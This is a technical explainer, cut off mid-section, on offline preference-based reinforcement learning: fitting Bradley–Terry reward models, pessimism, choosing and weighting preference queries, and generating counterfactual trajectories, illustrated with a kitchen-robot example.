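# Reweighting Preference Queries with Counterfactual Trajectories in Offline Preference Learning

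## Learning a reward and a policy from recorded comparisons

Offline preference learning trains a decision-making system, such as a robot's controller, from a fixed set of recordings and a person's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. In the standard form, someone specifies the reward and the system learns by practising in its environment. In offline preference learning, nobody writes the reward down, because for many tasks nobody knows how to. The system also does not practise in the real environment while it learns, because that would be slow, costly or dangerous. For example, a hospital cannot let a half-trained program treat patients to find out what works, but it has records of past treatment.

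Human judgements are scarce, and the recordings show the behaviour of an earlier controller, which will differ from that of the newly trained one. Some comparisons therefore affect the final behaviour more than others. One family of approaches uses counterfactual trajectories to find these comparisons, then has people judge them first or gives them more weight. Counterfactual trajectories are unrecorded and represent what would happen under other actions. No established method appears to combine all of this, but separate lines of work with the same basic setting supply the parts.

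### States, actions and recorded runs

Suppose a kitchen robot arm has a log of a few thousand past runs. At each moment the arm and its surroundings are in some state, described by details such as the arm's joint angles and the positions of the gripper and the kettle. The arm takes an action, which is a command to its motors, and a new state follows. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the gripper closes on the kettle's handle. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the log, whether the actions came from a person with a joystick, an old control program or a mixture of several sources. The learned policy is the one that training produces.

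If every state and action carries a reward $r(s,a)$, the return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a constant discount factor per step.) A standard tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

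where $d_0$ gives the chance of each starting state and $T$ the chance of each next state. Only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ change from one policy to another; the physics of the kitchen stays as it is. The aim is a policy with a high expected return $J(\pi)$. The policy error is the shortfall, the expected return of the best policy (or of some stated comparison policy) minus that of the learned policy, both measured with the true reward that training never observes.

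Papers differ slightly in what they keep fixed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard a setup in which the learner receives a fixed log of trajectories without rewards and a fixed set of labelled pairs of segments from that log. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) fixes only the log. Its algorithm picks pairs from the log during training and asks a person to compare them, which adds labels without the robot collecting new trajectories. Queries can be chosen only in this second setup.

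### Queries, labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A query shows a person two trajectory segments or two whole trajectories and asks which is better; the answer is the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work follows, though its system kept interacting with its environment during training. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and could choose one, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The average query took three to five seconds. The database recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

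Turning such answers into numbers requires an assumption about how people answer. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat r$ be a reward model, usually a neural network that scores a state and action, and let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of its scores over segment $A$. The model then sets the probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}.$$

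For example, segments $A$ and $B$ might each have three steps. In $A$, the arm grasps the kettle and lifts it, and the reward model assigns the steps rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, for a return of 2.2. In $B$, the gripper hovers over the counter and each step gets 0.4, for a return of 1.2. The returns differ by 1, so the predicted probability that $A$ is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A difference of 0 would give 0.50, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95.

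Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the labels look as probable as possible. With $y_i = 1$ when the person prefers the first segment of query $i$, $y_i = 0$ when the person prefers the second, and $P_i$ for the predicted probability of the first, the loss to minimise is

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-P_i)\,\big].$$

The example pair adds $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss if the person picks the lifted kettle and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if they pick the hovering gripper. The size of the gradient is proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability, which is 0.27 when the person makes the choice the model favored and 0.73 when they don't.

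Under the formula, the chance of human error approaches zero as the difference in reward between the two segments grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. This correction caps every probability at 0.95 and lowers the example's 0.73 to 0.71.

The formula depends only on the difference in return, so adding 100 to the return of every trajectory leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to an average of zero. Labels on segments of equal length cannot distinguish a reward model from the same model with 0.1 added to each step. The added 0.1 is harmless when all runs have the same length, because it raises every policy's return equally. It can do harm when runs may end early, because it raises the return of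 longer runs more.

### From labels to a policy

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, call the usual procedure two-step learning. The first step fits a reward model to the labels. The second uses that model in place of the true reward to find a policy with a high return. In the fully offline form, the reward model scores every recorded state and action, including those in the many runs that no person looked at, and an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the scored log. A few dozen labels can thus produce reward estimates for a million recorded steps. Some methods, such as that of Yang and colleagues, skip the reward model and fit the policy to the labels more directly, but the two-step procedure is still the usual one.

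The procedure can produce behaviour that the log does not contain in full. Shin and colleagues used a log of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. From comparisons of short segments, their method trained the robot to circle the maze counter-clockwise indefinitely, although no recorded run included a complete circle. In another test, the log held 1,000 random runs, each 200 steps long, of a cart with a pole hinged on top. The pole was upright and the cart in view for about 23 steps in an average recorded run, compared with about 111 under the learned policy.

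In the same paper, Shin and colleagues replaced every true reward in standard test logs with one constant, and the resulting policies were often just as good. On one log from a simulated hopping robot, the score was 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant. On a maze task, it was 135 with the true reward and 31 with the constant. A good score on the hopping robot log is therefore almost no evidence that a method learned a good reward or weighted its queries well.

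Theory indicates roughly how much data the two steps need. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) first consider a log in which each run of $H$ steps has a single noisy score. They prove a policy error of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ runs, up to logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy visits them to how often the behaviour policy does. With comparisons instead of scores, the logistic loss above replaces a squared-error fit, and the bound depends on $H$, $C$ and $n$ in the same way, up to constants of the preference model. To keep the same absolute error on runs twice as long, the guarantee requires sixteen times as many runs. The result assumes that some reward model in the chosen class matches the true reward, which nobody can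 check in practice.

### Why offline learning needs pessimism

A log records only what the behaviour policy did, but improving on that policy requires estimating what would have happened under different actions. Levine and colleagues place such "what if" questions at the core of offline learning. If fast movements near the stove happened to win a few comparisons, the reward model may give a high score to flinging the kettle, which no recorded run shows. A search for the highest-scoring policy will then favour flinging the kettle. Practice in the real kitchen would reveal the mistake after one attempt, but in offline learning it goes undetected until the robot is in use.

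Pessimism is the standard remedy: score behaviour low where the data leave its value uncertain. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two simple ways to do it, which are to hold the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and to replace estimates of future reward with deliberately low ones. Xu and colleagues discuss two versions of the former. The common version subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies,

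$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(\tau)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_b),$$

where $\pi_b$ is an imitation of the behaviour policy, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Their own method instead forbids any action to which $\pi_b$ gives less than some threshold probability. Flinging the kettle would then not be an option at all, whatever its score.

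A method can also be cautious about the reward itself. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) keeps every reward model that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy whose worst score across that set is highest. Each score is the policy's return minus the average return of a reference set of trajectories. The subtraction is needed because comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, so a reward model could otherwise lower all returns together without fitting the labels any worse. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation. It trains several value estimates and uses a smaller discount factor wherever they disagree most, so that uncertain estimates of later reward count for less.

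With any of these, enough pessimism makes the learned policy a copy of the behaviour policy, so the labels have no effect on it.

### What a weight can do

The loss above counts every labelled query once. Giving query $i$ a weight $w_i \ge 0$ changes it to

$$L_w(\hat r) = -\sum_i w_i\,\big[\,y_i \log P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-P_i)\,\big].$$

A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the labelled query, and a weight of 0 deletes it. If the person preferred the hovering gripper, a weight of 3 raises that pair's contribution from 1.31 to 3.94 and triples its pull on the reward model. Unequal weights are already common in the form of resampling. Christiano and colleagues, for example, train several reward models, each on a random sample of the labelled queries drawn with replacement, so a query may appear twice for one model and not at all for another. Systematic choices of $w_i$ include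 the importance weight, which makes the labelled queries stand in for queries from a different distribution.

The word "weight" also covers two other operations in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A weight can be used before labelling, to decide whether to ask a query. Shin and colleagues, for example, compute $p(1-p)$ for each pair, where $p$ is the share of their reward models that predict a win for $A$, and ask about the pair with the highest value. The value is 0.25 when the models split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Asking a query takes human time, and later reweighting cannot recover the label of a query that was never asked. Scaling a labelled query in $L_w$ takes no human time and can be undone by refitting the reward model.

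A weight can also scale a trajectory in the policy loss. When the policy learns by imitating recorded runs, that loss is

$$L_v(\pi) = -\sum_j v_j \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^j \mid s_t^j),$$

with one weight $v_j$ per run. Here the weight belongs to a single trajectory rather than a pair, the trajectory needs no label, and the reward model stays as it was. Advantage-weighted regression, the offline algorithm behind most of the results of Shin and colleagues, works in a similar way with weights on single actions: it imitates the log but leans towards actions that score better than usual. With a reward of zero everywhere it turns into plain imitation, which helps to explain the hopper result.

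A number that suits one of these purposes may be wrong for another. For example, a pair whose answer is nearly certain is a poor choice for a new query, but if its label is already in the dataset, there may be no reason to give it less weight.

Query weights also differ from step weights, which apply to single steps inside a segment. A label covers a whole segment without showing which moments decided it, and step weights are an attempt to identify those moments. In search-based preference weighting, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weight each step by its similarity to the nearest step of an expert demonstration and put the weighted sum of rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. Step weights therefore change the predicted probability. If all the weight in the kettle example fell on the middle step of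 each segment, the difference in return would drop from 1 to 0.5 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.62. A query weight of 3 leaves the current reward model's prediction at 0.73 and triples the pair's contribution to the loss.

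## Why some queries matter more to the policy than others

A reward model fitted to a limited number of labels will be wrong about some trajectories. Whether a mistake makes the learned policy worse depends on which trajectories it affects, and a few lines of algebra show which ones matter.

### The policy error as an error on pairs

Let $R(\tau)$ be the true return of a trajectory and $\hat R(\tau)$ the return that the reward model gives it. The difference

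$$D(\tau) = R(\tau) - \hat R(\tau)$$

is positive where the reward model underrates a trajectory and negative where it overrates one. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy, $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the expected fitted return of a policy. Since $R = \hat R + D$ for every trajectory, the policy error splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tau^*) - D(\hat\tau)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big],$$

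with $\tau^*$ drawn from the best policy and $\hat\tau$ from the learned policy. If the learned policy maximises the fitted return, then no policy has a higher fitted return, and the gap $\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at most zero. In that case the policy error is no larger than the expected value of $D(\tau^*) - D(\hat\tau)$.

Regrouping the terms gives

$$D(\tau^*) - D(\hat\tau) = \big[R(\tau^*) - R(\hat\tau)\big] - \big[\hat R(\tau^*) - \hat R(\hat\tau)\big],$$

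which is the reward model's mistake about how much better one trajectory is than the other. The Bradley–Terry model turns exactly this kind of difference into a probability, so a label on the pair bears directly on the mistake. The constant that labels leave undetermined cancels out.

The kitchen robot makes the point with three kinds of behaviour and some invented numbers.

| Behaviour | True return | Fitted return | $D$ |
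|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the kettle | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hovering over the counter | 4 | 11 | −7 |
| Flinging the kettle | 0 | 12 | −12 |

The best policy lifts the kettle. A policy trained on this reward model flings it, and the policy error is 10. The identity gives the same number, because $D$ differs by 13 between lifting and flinging, the gap in fitted return is 9 − 12 = −3, and 13 − 3 = 10. The error of 7 on hovering does not enter the calculation, and correcting it perfectly would not stop the robot from flinging the kettle.

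Suppose that people compare lifts with flings until the fitted return of flinging drops to 0, while the other two fitted returns do not change. The robot switches to hovering, because its fitted return of 11 is higher than lifting's 9, and the policy error is 6. The mistake about hovering, which was harmless before, now accounts for nearly all of that error, so the pair to ask about is a lift and a hover.

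The comparisons relevant to the policy error are between the best policy's trajectories and the learned policy's. An offline learner has neither, because the best policy is unknown and the learned policy did not exist when the data was logged. The learned policy's trajectories also change whenever training updates the policy, so queries that were well chosen at the start can become irrelevant later.

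The pair of a lift and a fling also shows how this differs from choosing queries by disagreement, as Shin and colleagues do. The fitted returns are 9 for the lift and 12 for the fling, so the reward model gives the lift about a 5% chance of winning. When the person picks the lift, the label causes a large update to the model. But if several reward models all overrate flinging, they predict the same wrong winner. Their disagreement is then zero, so choosing queries by disagreement would miss this pair.

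### Where the identity is weaker than it looks

The equality is exact and requires no assumptions about people or reward models, but the advice to query or upweight pairs of this kind is an inference from it and needs some care.

The identity concerns a signed average of the reward model's errors, so the model can be badly wrong about many individual pairs and still produce a good policy if the errors cancel. A label on another pair can also correct the error on the critical pair, because the reward model generalises. If it overrates flinging because it rewards fast movement, a label on two recorded runs that differ in speed may lower the fling's score too. The identity does not give the number of labels needed for the correction, or how much the model can learn about an unrecorded pair from a recorded one, which depends on the model and the log.

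Pessimism changes the gap in fitted return. A cautious method deliberately does not maximise the fitted return, so the gap can be positive. With the usual penalty of $\alpha$ times the distance from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the learned policy has a penalised score at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, and rearranging gives

$$\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi) \le \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_b).$$

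Caution can thus add at most $\alpha$ times the distance between the best policy and the log to the policy error. This bound is useless when the best policy does something that never appears in the log. It then makes more sense to measure the error against the best policy that the log can support, and the identity allows this because any comparison policy can replace $\pi^*$ in it. The bound also assumes that training finds the maximiser, but offline training may miss it because it can estimate a policy's return only from the log.

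### Queries that miss the current policy

Practitioners had already found that elaborate rules for picking informative queries often did little better than picking at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which appears to be the first clear statement of the problem. The usual rules try to improve the reward model everywhere, and the queries they choose often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. The label then improves the reward model in a region that the policy does not visit.

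In Hu and colleagues' first demonstration, an agent on a plane has to move from the point (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), with a true reward equal to minus its distance from the goal. It learns with PEBBLE, a popular online method that stores all past experience in a replay buffer and draws queries from it. The agent gets eight queries in total, each a pair of five-step segments. Hu and colleagues chose the queries at random, by disagreement, or from the segments that the agent had collected most recently. Random selection and disagreement typically picked segments outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned clearly faster from recent segments. The reward learned from them did not match the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly, which was more useful for this task.

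Their full method, QPA, keeps a small buffer of recent trajectories, ten in most tasks, and draws query pairs from it at random. It needs one reward model, whereas PEBBLE trained three to measure disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three tasks with a robot arm, with five training runs per setting. A script labelled the pairs using the true reward. The comparison included SURF, which extends PEBBLE by using the reward model to label unlabelled pairs, and an agent trained on the true reward. The table gives average final scores with standard deviations; the door task's scores are success rates in per cent.

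| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (100) | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running (1,000) | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door (2,000) | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |

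QPA had the highest average of the three preference methods in all fifteen settings that Hu and colleagues tabulate. On the walker, it scored 672 with 60 labels, more than PEBBLE reached with 150. The results on the arm tasks are much less convincing, because a lead of six percentage points means little when five runs spread by 38.

Besides changing the queries, QPA draws half of the data for its value estimates from recent trajectories and cuts twenty shorter pairs out of each labelled pair. A cleaner test adds only the new query rule to PEBBLE, on two walker tasks and the cheetah task. The segments that PEBBLE normally queried had low probability under the current policy. The new rule raised that probability substantially, and scores rose too. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of queries matters apart from the other two changes. A small test with 100 human labels on the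 cheetah task also supported this, though the labellers were members of the research team.

Hu and colleagues also support the idea with a bound. If the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits is at most $\epsilon$, and the estimated values are off by at most $\alpha$ (here an error, not the degree of caution), then the estimated value of the current policy is off by at most

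$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can grow to an error of 1 in value. The bound covers only the current policy. In the terms of the identity, it controls $D(\hat\tau)$ and leaves $D(\tau^*)$ alone, so a learner could know the value of its own mediocre behaviour very accurately and have no idea that something better exists.

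### Why recent behaviour is enough online

QPA's success is therefore a little surprising, since both segments in its pairs come from nearly the same policy. The identity can explain this, although Hu and colleagues argue from their bound. If we replace $\pi^*$ with a policy only slightly better than the current one, its trajectories look much like the current policy's better attempts, so a batch of recent trajectories contains rough examples of both. Labels on such pairs guide the next small improvement. The improved policy then acts in the environment and generates the examples for the following improvement.

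QPA depends on the learner being able to act. If the reward model overrates some new behaviour, the policy tries it, the attempt enters the recent buffer, and a person sees it and marks it down. To encourage exploration, QPA also trains the policy with a bonus for varied actions, which Hu and colleagues report is important to its performance.

None of this carries over directly to a fixed log. The most recent runs in a log are just the last ones recorded. They have no special connection to the policy in training, which is never run to see what it would do. OPRIDE (Yang et al.) identifies two main reasons why offline queries yield so little: inefficient exploration and overoptimisation of the learned reward, as with the flung kettle.

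### How close to the policy a query should be

Staying close to the current policy can make queries too similar to one another. Hu and colleagues found that a buffer of recent segments does not always help if it is too small, and suggest that its segments are too alike to be informative. *PB²* (2025), a paper on training several policies at once to get more varied queries, describes how a single policy tends to produce increasingly similar pairs, which people often label inconsistently because the differences are minor. This noise degrades the reward model.

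Performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give more support for a wider selection of queries in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They find that a reward model is reliable on trajectories like those with labels but less reliable on the unfamiliar ones that exploration brings in. Errors close to the current policy do the most direct damage because they misdirect the next update. Their method, PPE, pushes the agent to explore thinly sampled regions near its policy, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in the queries. They report that PPE makes better use of labels than the methods they compare it with across a range of control tasks. An earlier workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in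 Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reported that encouraging diversity in the feedback improved efficiency substantially.

The two findings are probably compatible. Queries from an old replay buffer show what the policy used to do, while unfamiliar trajectories near the current policy contain behaviour it may adopt next. The identity gives that behaviour weight as soon as the policy adopts it. Distance from the current policy would then be a poor guide on its own, because it doesn't distinguish behaviour the policy has abandoned from behaviour it may adopt.

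In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace recency with a direct measure, how likely the current policy is to produce the behaviour in a query. They warn that selecting queries by this measure alone makes guidance too local, so the reward model overfits to early labels and the learner overestimates how good its behaviour is. To counter this, their method, PoLiCER, resets the reward model and the associated value estimates when those estimates indicate a need. They report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms existing methods on locomotion and robot arm tasks.

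PoLiCER also learns online, but its measure is easier to use offline than recency is. A policy assigns a probability to any action in any state, so recorded runs can be scored by how well they match the learned policy. But the scores can only rank runs that are in the log. If the learned policy throws kettles and no recorded run shows that, every recorded run is a poor match, and even the best match may be unrelated to the error.

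### Better reward models, similar policies

If only some errors matter to the policy, a better reward model need not give a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports such a result in the offline setting. The paper compares five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty, including its own method, PreferenceEKF, which tracks uncertainty in a few hundred directions instead of across all the network's parameters. Each method chooses 60 queries from a fixed log, either at random or by how much the answer should reveal about the reward model. The queries are pairs of 50-step segments with simulated labels. The tests cover 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline logs, with walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes.

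The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted the labels of held-out queries, and PreferenceEKF did as well as or better than the others over 12 random seeds. Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards with a standard offline algorithm, over five seeds. All the methods produced policies with similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward.

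One might expect this from the identity. The held-out queries are random pairs from the log, so the test measures the reward model's errors on recorded behaviour. The policy error depends on pairs that compare the learned policy's behaviour with better behaviour, so a method can do much better on recorded pairs without reducing the policy error.

But the same result has more mundane explanations. An offline algorithm may hardly use the reward, as with Shin and colleagues' hopping robot log. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by also training policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, the zero-reward policies performed worst and the true-reward policies performed best, which suggests that reward usually made some difference. However, if 60 labels are enough for even the weakest reward model to bring the policy close to the true-reward score, a better reward model can't raise the score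 much further.

Part of the difference in prediction may also come from the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect how policies rank. Suppose one segment's true reward is 1 higher than another's, so that people prefer it 73% of the time. A reward model that doubles every reward would predict 88%, and its average log-likelihood would be −0.67 per query instead of −0.58. But the ranking of policies would stay the same, and Zhou and Biyik normalise the rewards before training the policy, so the overconfident model can still lead to the same policy.

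So the result is consistent with the identity but gives it little support. Zhou and Biyik claim only that their reward models produce competitive policies, and they leave the relation between reward learning and policy learning to later work. A sharper test could use simulation, where the true reward is available. It would keep only the tasks on which true and zero rewards lead to clearly different policies, run each learned policy, and pair its trajectories with those of a much better policy. If the identity matters in practice, the reward model's errors on these pairs should predict the final return better than its errors on random pairs from the log.

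## What a counterfactual trajectory is and how one is generated

The pairs most directly relevant to the policy error compare a trajectory from the learned policy with a better one, but a fixed log may contain neither. An offline method therefore needs substitutes. Researchers call many kinds of substitutes "counterfactual", and these differ in what they keep from the logged data and in how they can fail.

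### Five uses of the word

Suppose the log contains a run in which the arm grasped the kettle quickly, the handle happened to be wet, and the kettle slipped. Five kinds of trajectory could be paired with this run.

| Kind of trajectory | Kitchen example | Chance events |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated run under another policy | The learned policy grasps the kettle slowly in a simulation | Drawn afresh, so the handle may be dry |
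| The same run with other actions | The arm grasps slowly, and the handle is as wet as it was | Kept from the recorded run |
| The best behaviour under another reward | The arm flings the kettle, because a rival reward model favours speed | Drawn afresh |
| A recorded neighbour that did better | Another run in the log starts in a similar way and ends with the kettle lifted | Those of the other run |
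| An edited copy | The recorded run, with the gripper closing half a second later | Copied with the unedited steps |

In causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, a trajectory is counterfactual only if it is the same run with different actions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a car to distinguish counterfactual questions from questions about the effect of an action. Trials can answer whether braking hard will avoid an accident, but whether hard braking prevented an accident in an episode that is already over is a counterfactual question. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, add that data on counterfactual questions are generally impossible to collect, because such questions concern a hypothetical version of events that already happened.

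The looser kinds can still be useful. If one reward model rewards speed and another rewards steadiness, planning for each gives a fling and a lift, respectively, and a person's choice between them is evidence about which model is right. The CRED method builds queries from such trajectories. However, "the best behaviour under another reward" only describes what to simulate, and a simulator or learned dynamics model is still needed to generate the trajectory.

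### Replaying a run with its chance events

The strict procedure starts from a structural causal model, which describes the environment by an equation

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

The noise term $u_t$ stands for everything besides the state and action that affects the next state, such as a slip of the gripper. Once $u_t$ has a value, nothing random remains. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, apply a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

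1. Infer the noise from what happened (abduction).
2. Replace the recorded action with another (action).
3. Compute the next state from the new action and the inferred noise (prediction).

For example, suppose the arm pushes a cup along the counter, and the cup's position in centimetres follows $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + u_t$. The cup started at 10, the arm pushed it by 5, and it stopped at 13, so the noise $u_t$ was −2. If the arm had pushed it by 8 with the same noise, the cup would have stopped at 10 + 8 − 2 = 16. An ordinary simulation would draw new noise, and its results would scatter around 18 if the noise averages zero.

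A whole trajectory repeats this at every step, using the noise from the recorded run and the states from the replay. If the arm's second push of 5 took the cup from 13 to 19, the noise was +1. In the replay, the cup starts that step at 16, so the same push and noise take it to 22. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes how the single steps combine into a version of the environment specific to one recorded run, with its own transition probabilities at each step. A planner can then search this version for the fewest action changes that would have led to a better result.

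The replay is accurate only if the noise does not depend on the state or action. If the cup stopped short because of a sticky patch at 13 cm, a harder push might have carried it across. The patch then belongs in the state, and treating it as noise gives a wrong answer.

In practice nobody knows $f$. Lu and colleagues prove that the counterfactual next state is still recoverable if the noise is independent of the state and action and $f$ is smooth and strictly monotonic in the noise. When the state is a single number and more noise raises the outcome of every action, the outcome and the noise are at the same percentile. A cup that stopped at the 20th percentile of results for a soft push therefore had noise at the 20th percentile, and a hard push with the same noise would have sent it to the 20th percentile of results for hard pushes. Both distributions can be estimated from the log without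 knowing the exact form of $f$ or of the noise. But the noise must act in the same direction for every action. If more noise raised the outcome of soft pushes and lowered that of hard ones, the right answer would be the 80th percentile, even though the two distributions would be unchanged. Lu and colleagues note that a network with positive weights can enforce monotonicity in the model, though this is no evidence that the real kitchen satisfies the condition.

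### When the recordings leave the answer open

Categorical outcomes, such as success and failure, are harder to handle. Suppose a quick grasp and a slow grasp each lift the kettle half the time, and the quick grasp failed in one recorded run. These success rates don't determine whether the slow grasp would have worked in that run.

- If both grasps fail whenever the handle is wet, and it is wet half the time, the slow grasp would have failed too. The probability is 0.
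- If each grasp slips for its own unrelated reasons, the probability is 0.5.
- If quick grasps work only on empty kettles and slow grasps only on full ones, and the log does not record which is which, the slow grasp would certainly have worked. The probability is 1.

All three accounts predict the same log, because no run contains both grasps under the same conditions. More recordings would not help. In general, the probability is

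$$P(\text{slow works} \mid \text{quick failed}) = \frac{P(\text{slow works and quick fails})}{P(\text{quick fails})}.$$

The log gives the denominator, 0.5. The numerator depends on how both grasps would turn out in the same case, and the separate success rates only restrict it to between 0 and 0.5. Other success rates can give a narrower range. If slow grasps worked 90% of the time, they could fail in at most 10% of all cases, so the answer would lie between 0.8 and 1.

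Lally and colleagues compute such ranges for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their causal model gives a probability to every possible assignment of next states to state-action pairs. With 10 states and 4 actions there are $10^{40}$ such assignments, so direct optimisation is infeasible. The paper's main technical contribution is a set of formulas for the bounds. The formulas also account for uncertainty in the transition probabilities, which arises because the log is finite. In the paper's example, a change of dose seems to save a patient with sepsis under the best estimate of the probabilities but not under other estimates that fit the records equally well.

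Lally and colleagues report that, without further assumptions, the ranges tend to be loose or even span 0 to 1, and that the looseness compounds over the steps of a run. They therefore add two assumptions, one of which, counterfactual stability, allows the outcome to change only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. In the kettle example both grasps have the same odds, so the assumption fixes the answer at 0. That answer is completely wrong if the empty and full kettles are the true explanation. The bounds hold for every causal model that satisfies the assumptions, but we cannot tell from the recordings whether the real environment satisfies them.

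For many uses in preference learning, leaving this question open does little harm. The bound on the policy error contains the expected value of $D(\tau^*) - D(\hat\tau)$, which equals the average of $D$ over the best policy's trajectories minus its average over the learned policy's. Neither average depends on how chance links a particular $\tau^*$ to a particular $\hat\tau$, so a fresh simulated run of each policy would do, provided that the simulation draws next states with the right probabilities. The link does matter for explaining what went wrong in one recorded run.

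### Causes that the log leaves out

Hidden confounding is a more serious problem because it makes the averages wrong as well. It occurs when something missing from the log affected both the recorded action and its result. Deng and colleagues give the example of medical records, where a patient's socioeconomic status may influence both treatment and recovery.

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a corridor beside a pool of lava. When the wind is unfavourable, moving forward pushes the agent into the lava. An expert who can observe the wind moves forward when it is favourable and otherwise waits. The log of the expert's behaviour does not record the wind, and none of the forward moves in it end in the lava. A dynamics model that fits this log perfectly will predict that moving forward is safe,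 and a learner that cannot observe the wind will use the corridor whatever the wind.

Suppose the wind is favourable 60% of the time. The chance that a forward move is safe, when the learner makes it regardless of the wind, is then

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times x,$$

where $x$ is the chance that a forward move would have been safe on the occasions when the expert waited. The log contains no information about $x$, so the answer lies between 0.6 and 1. Here $x$ is 0 and the true figure is 0.6, whereas the fitted model gives 1.

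Huang and colleagues keep the observed transitions for cases where the expert chose the action, and assume the worst outcome for the rest. With continuous actions, they must also assume that similar states and actions lead to similar outcomes, because an expert almost never takes exactly the same action twice. Their method also uses recordings of a non-expert to learn what bad outcomes look like. They report substantially higher success rates than the standard method on tasks with confounded demonstrations. In these tasks the agent has to reach a given state, and there are no preference labels.

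Confounding should not arise if a program produced the log and chose its actions from the recorded state alone. It can arise if a person controlled the robot with a joystick, because the person may react to things the log does not record. For example, an operator who sees that the handle is wet will slow down, so a log of only joint angles and positions will make quick grasps look safer than they are.

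### Rollouts of a learned dynamics model

The most common generator is a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It produces a fresh run under another policy, called a rollout:

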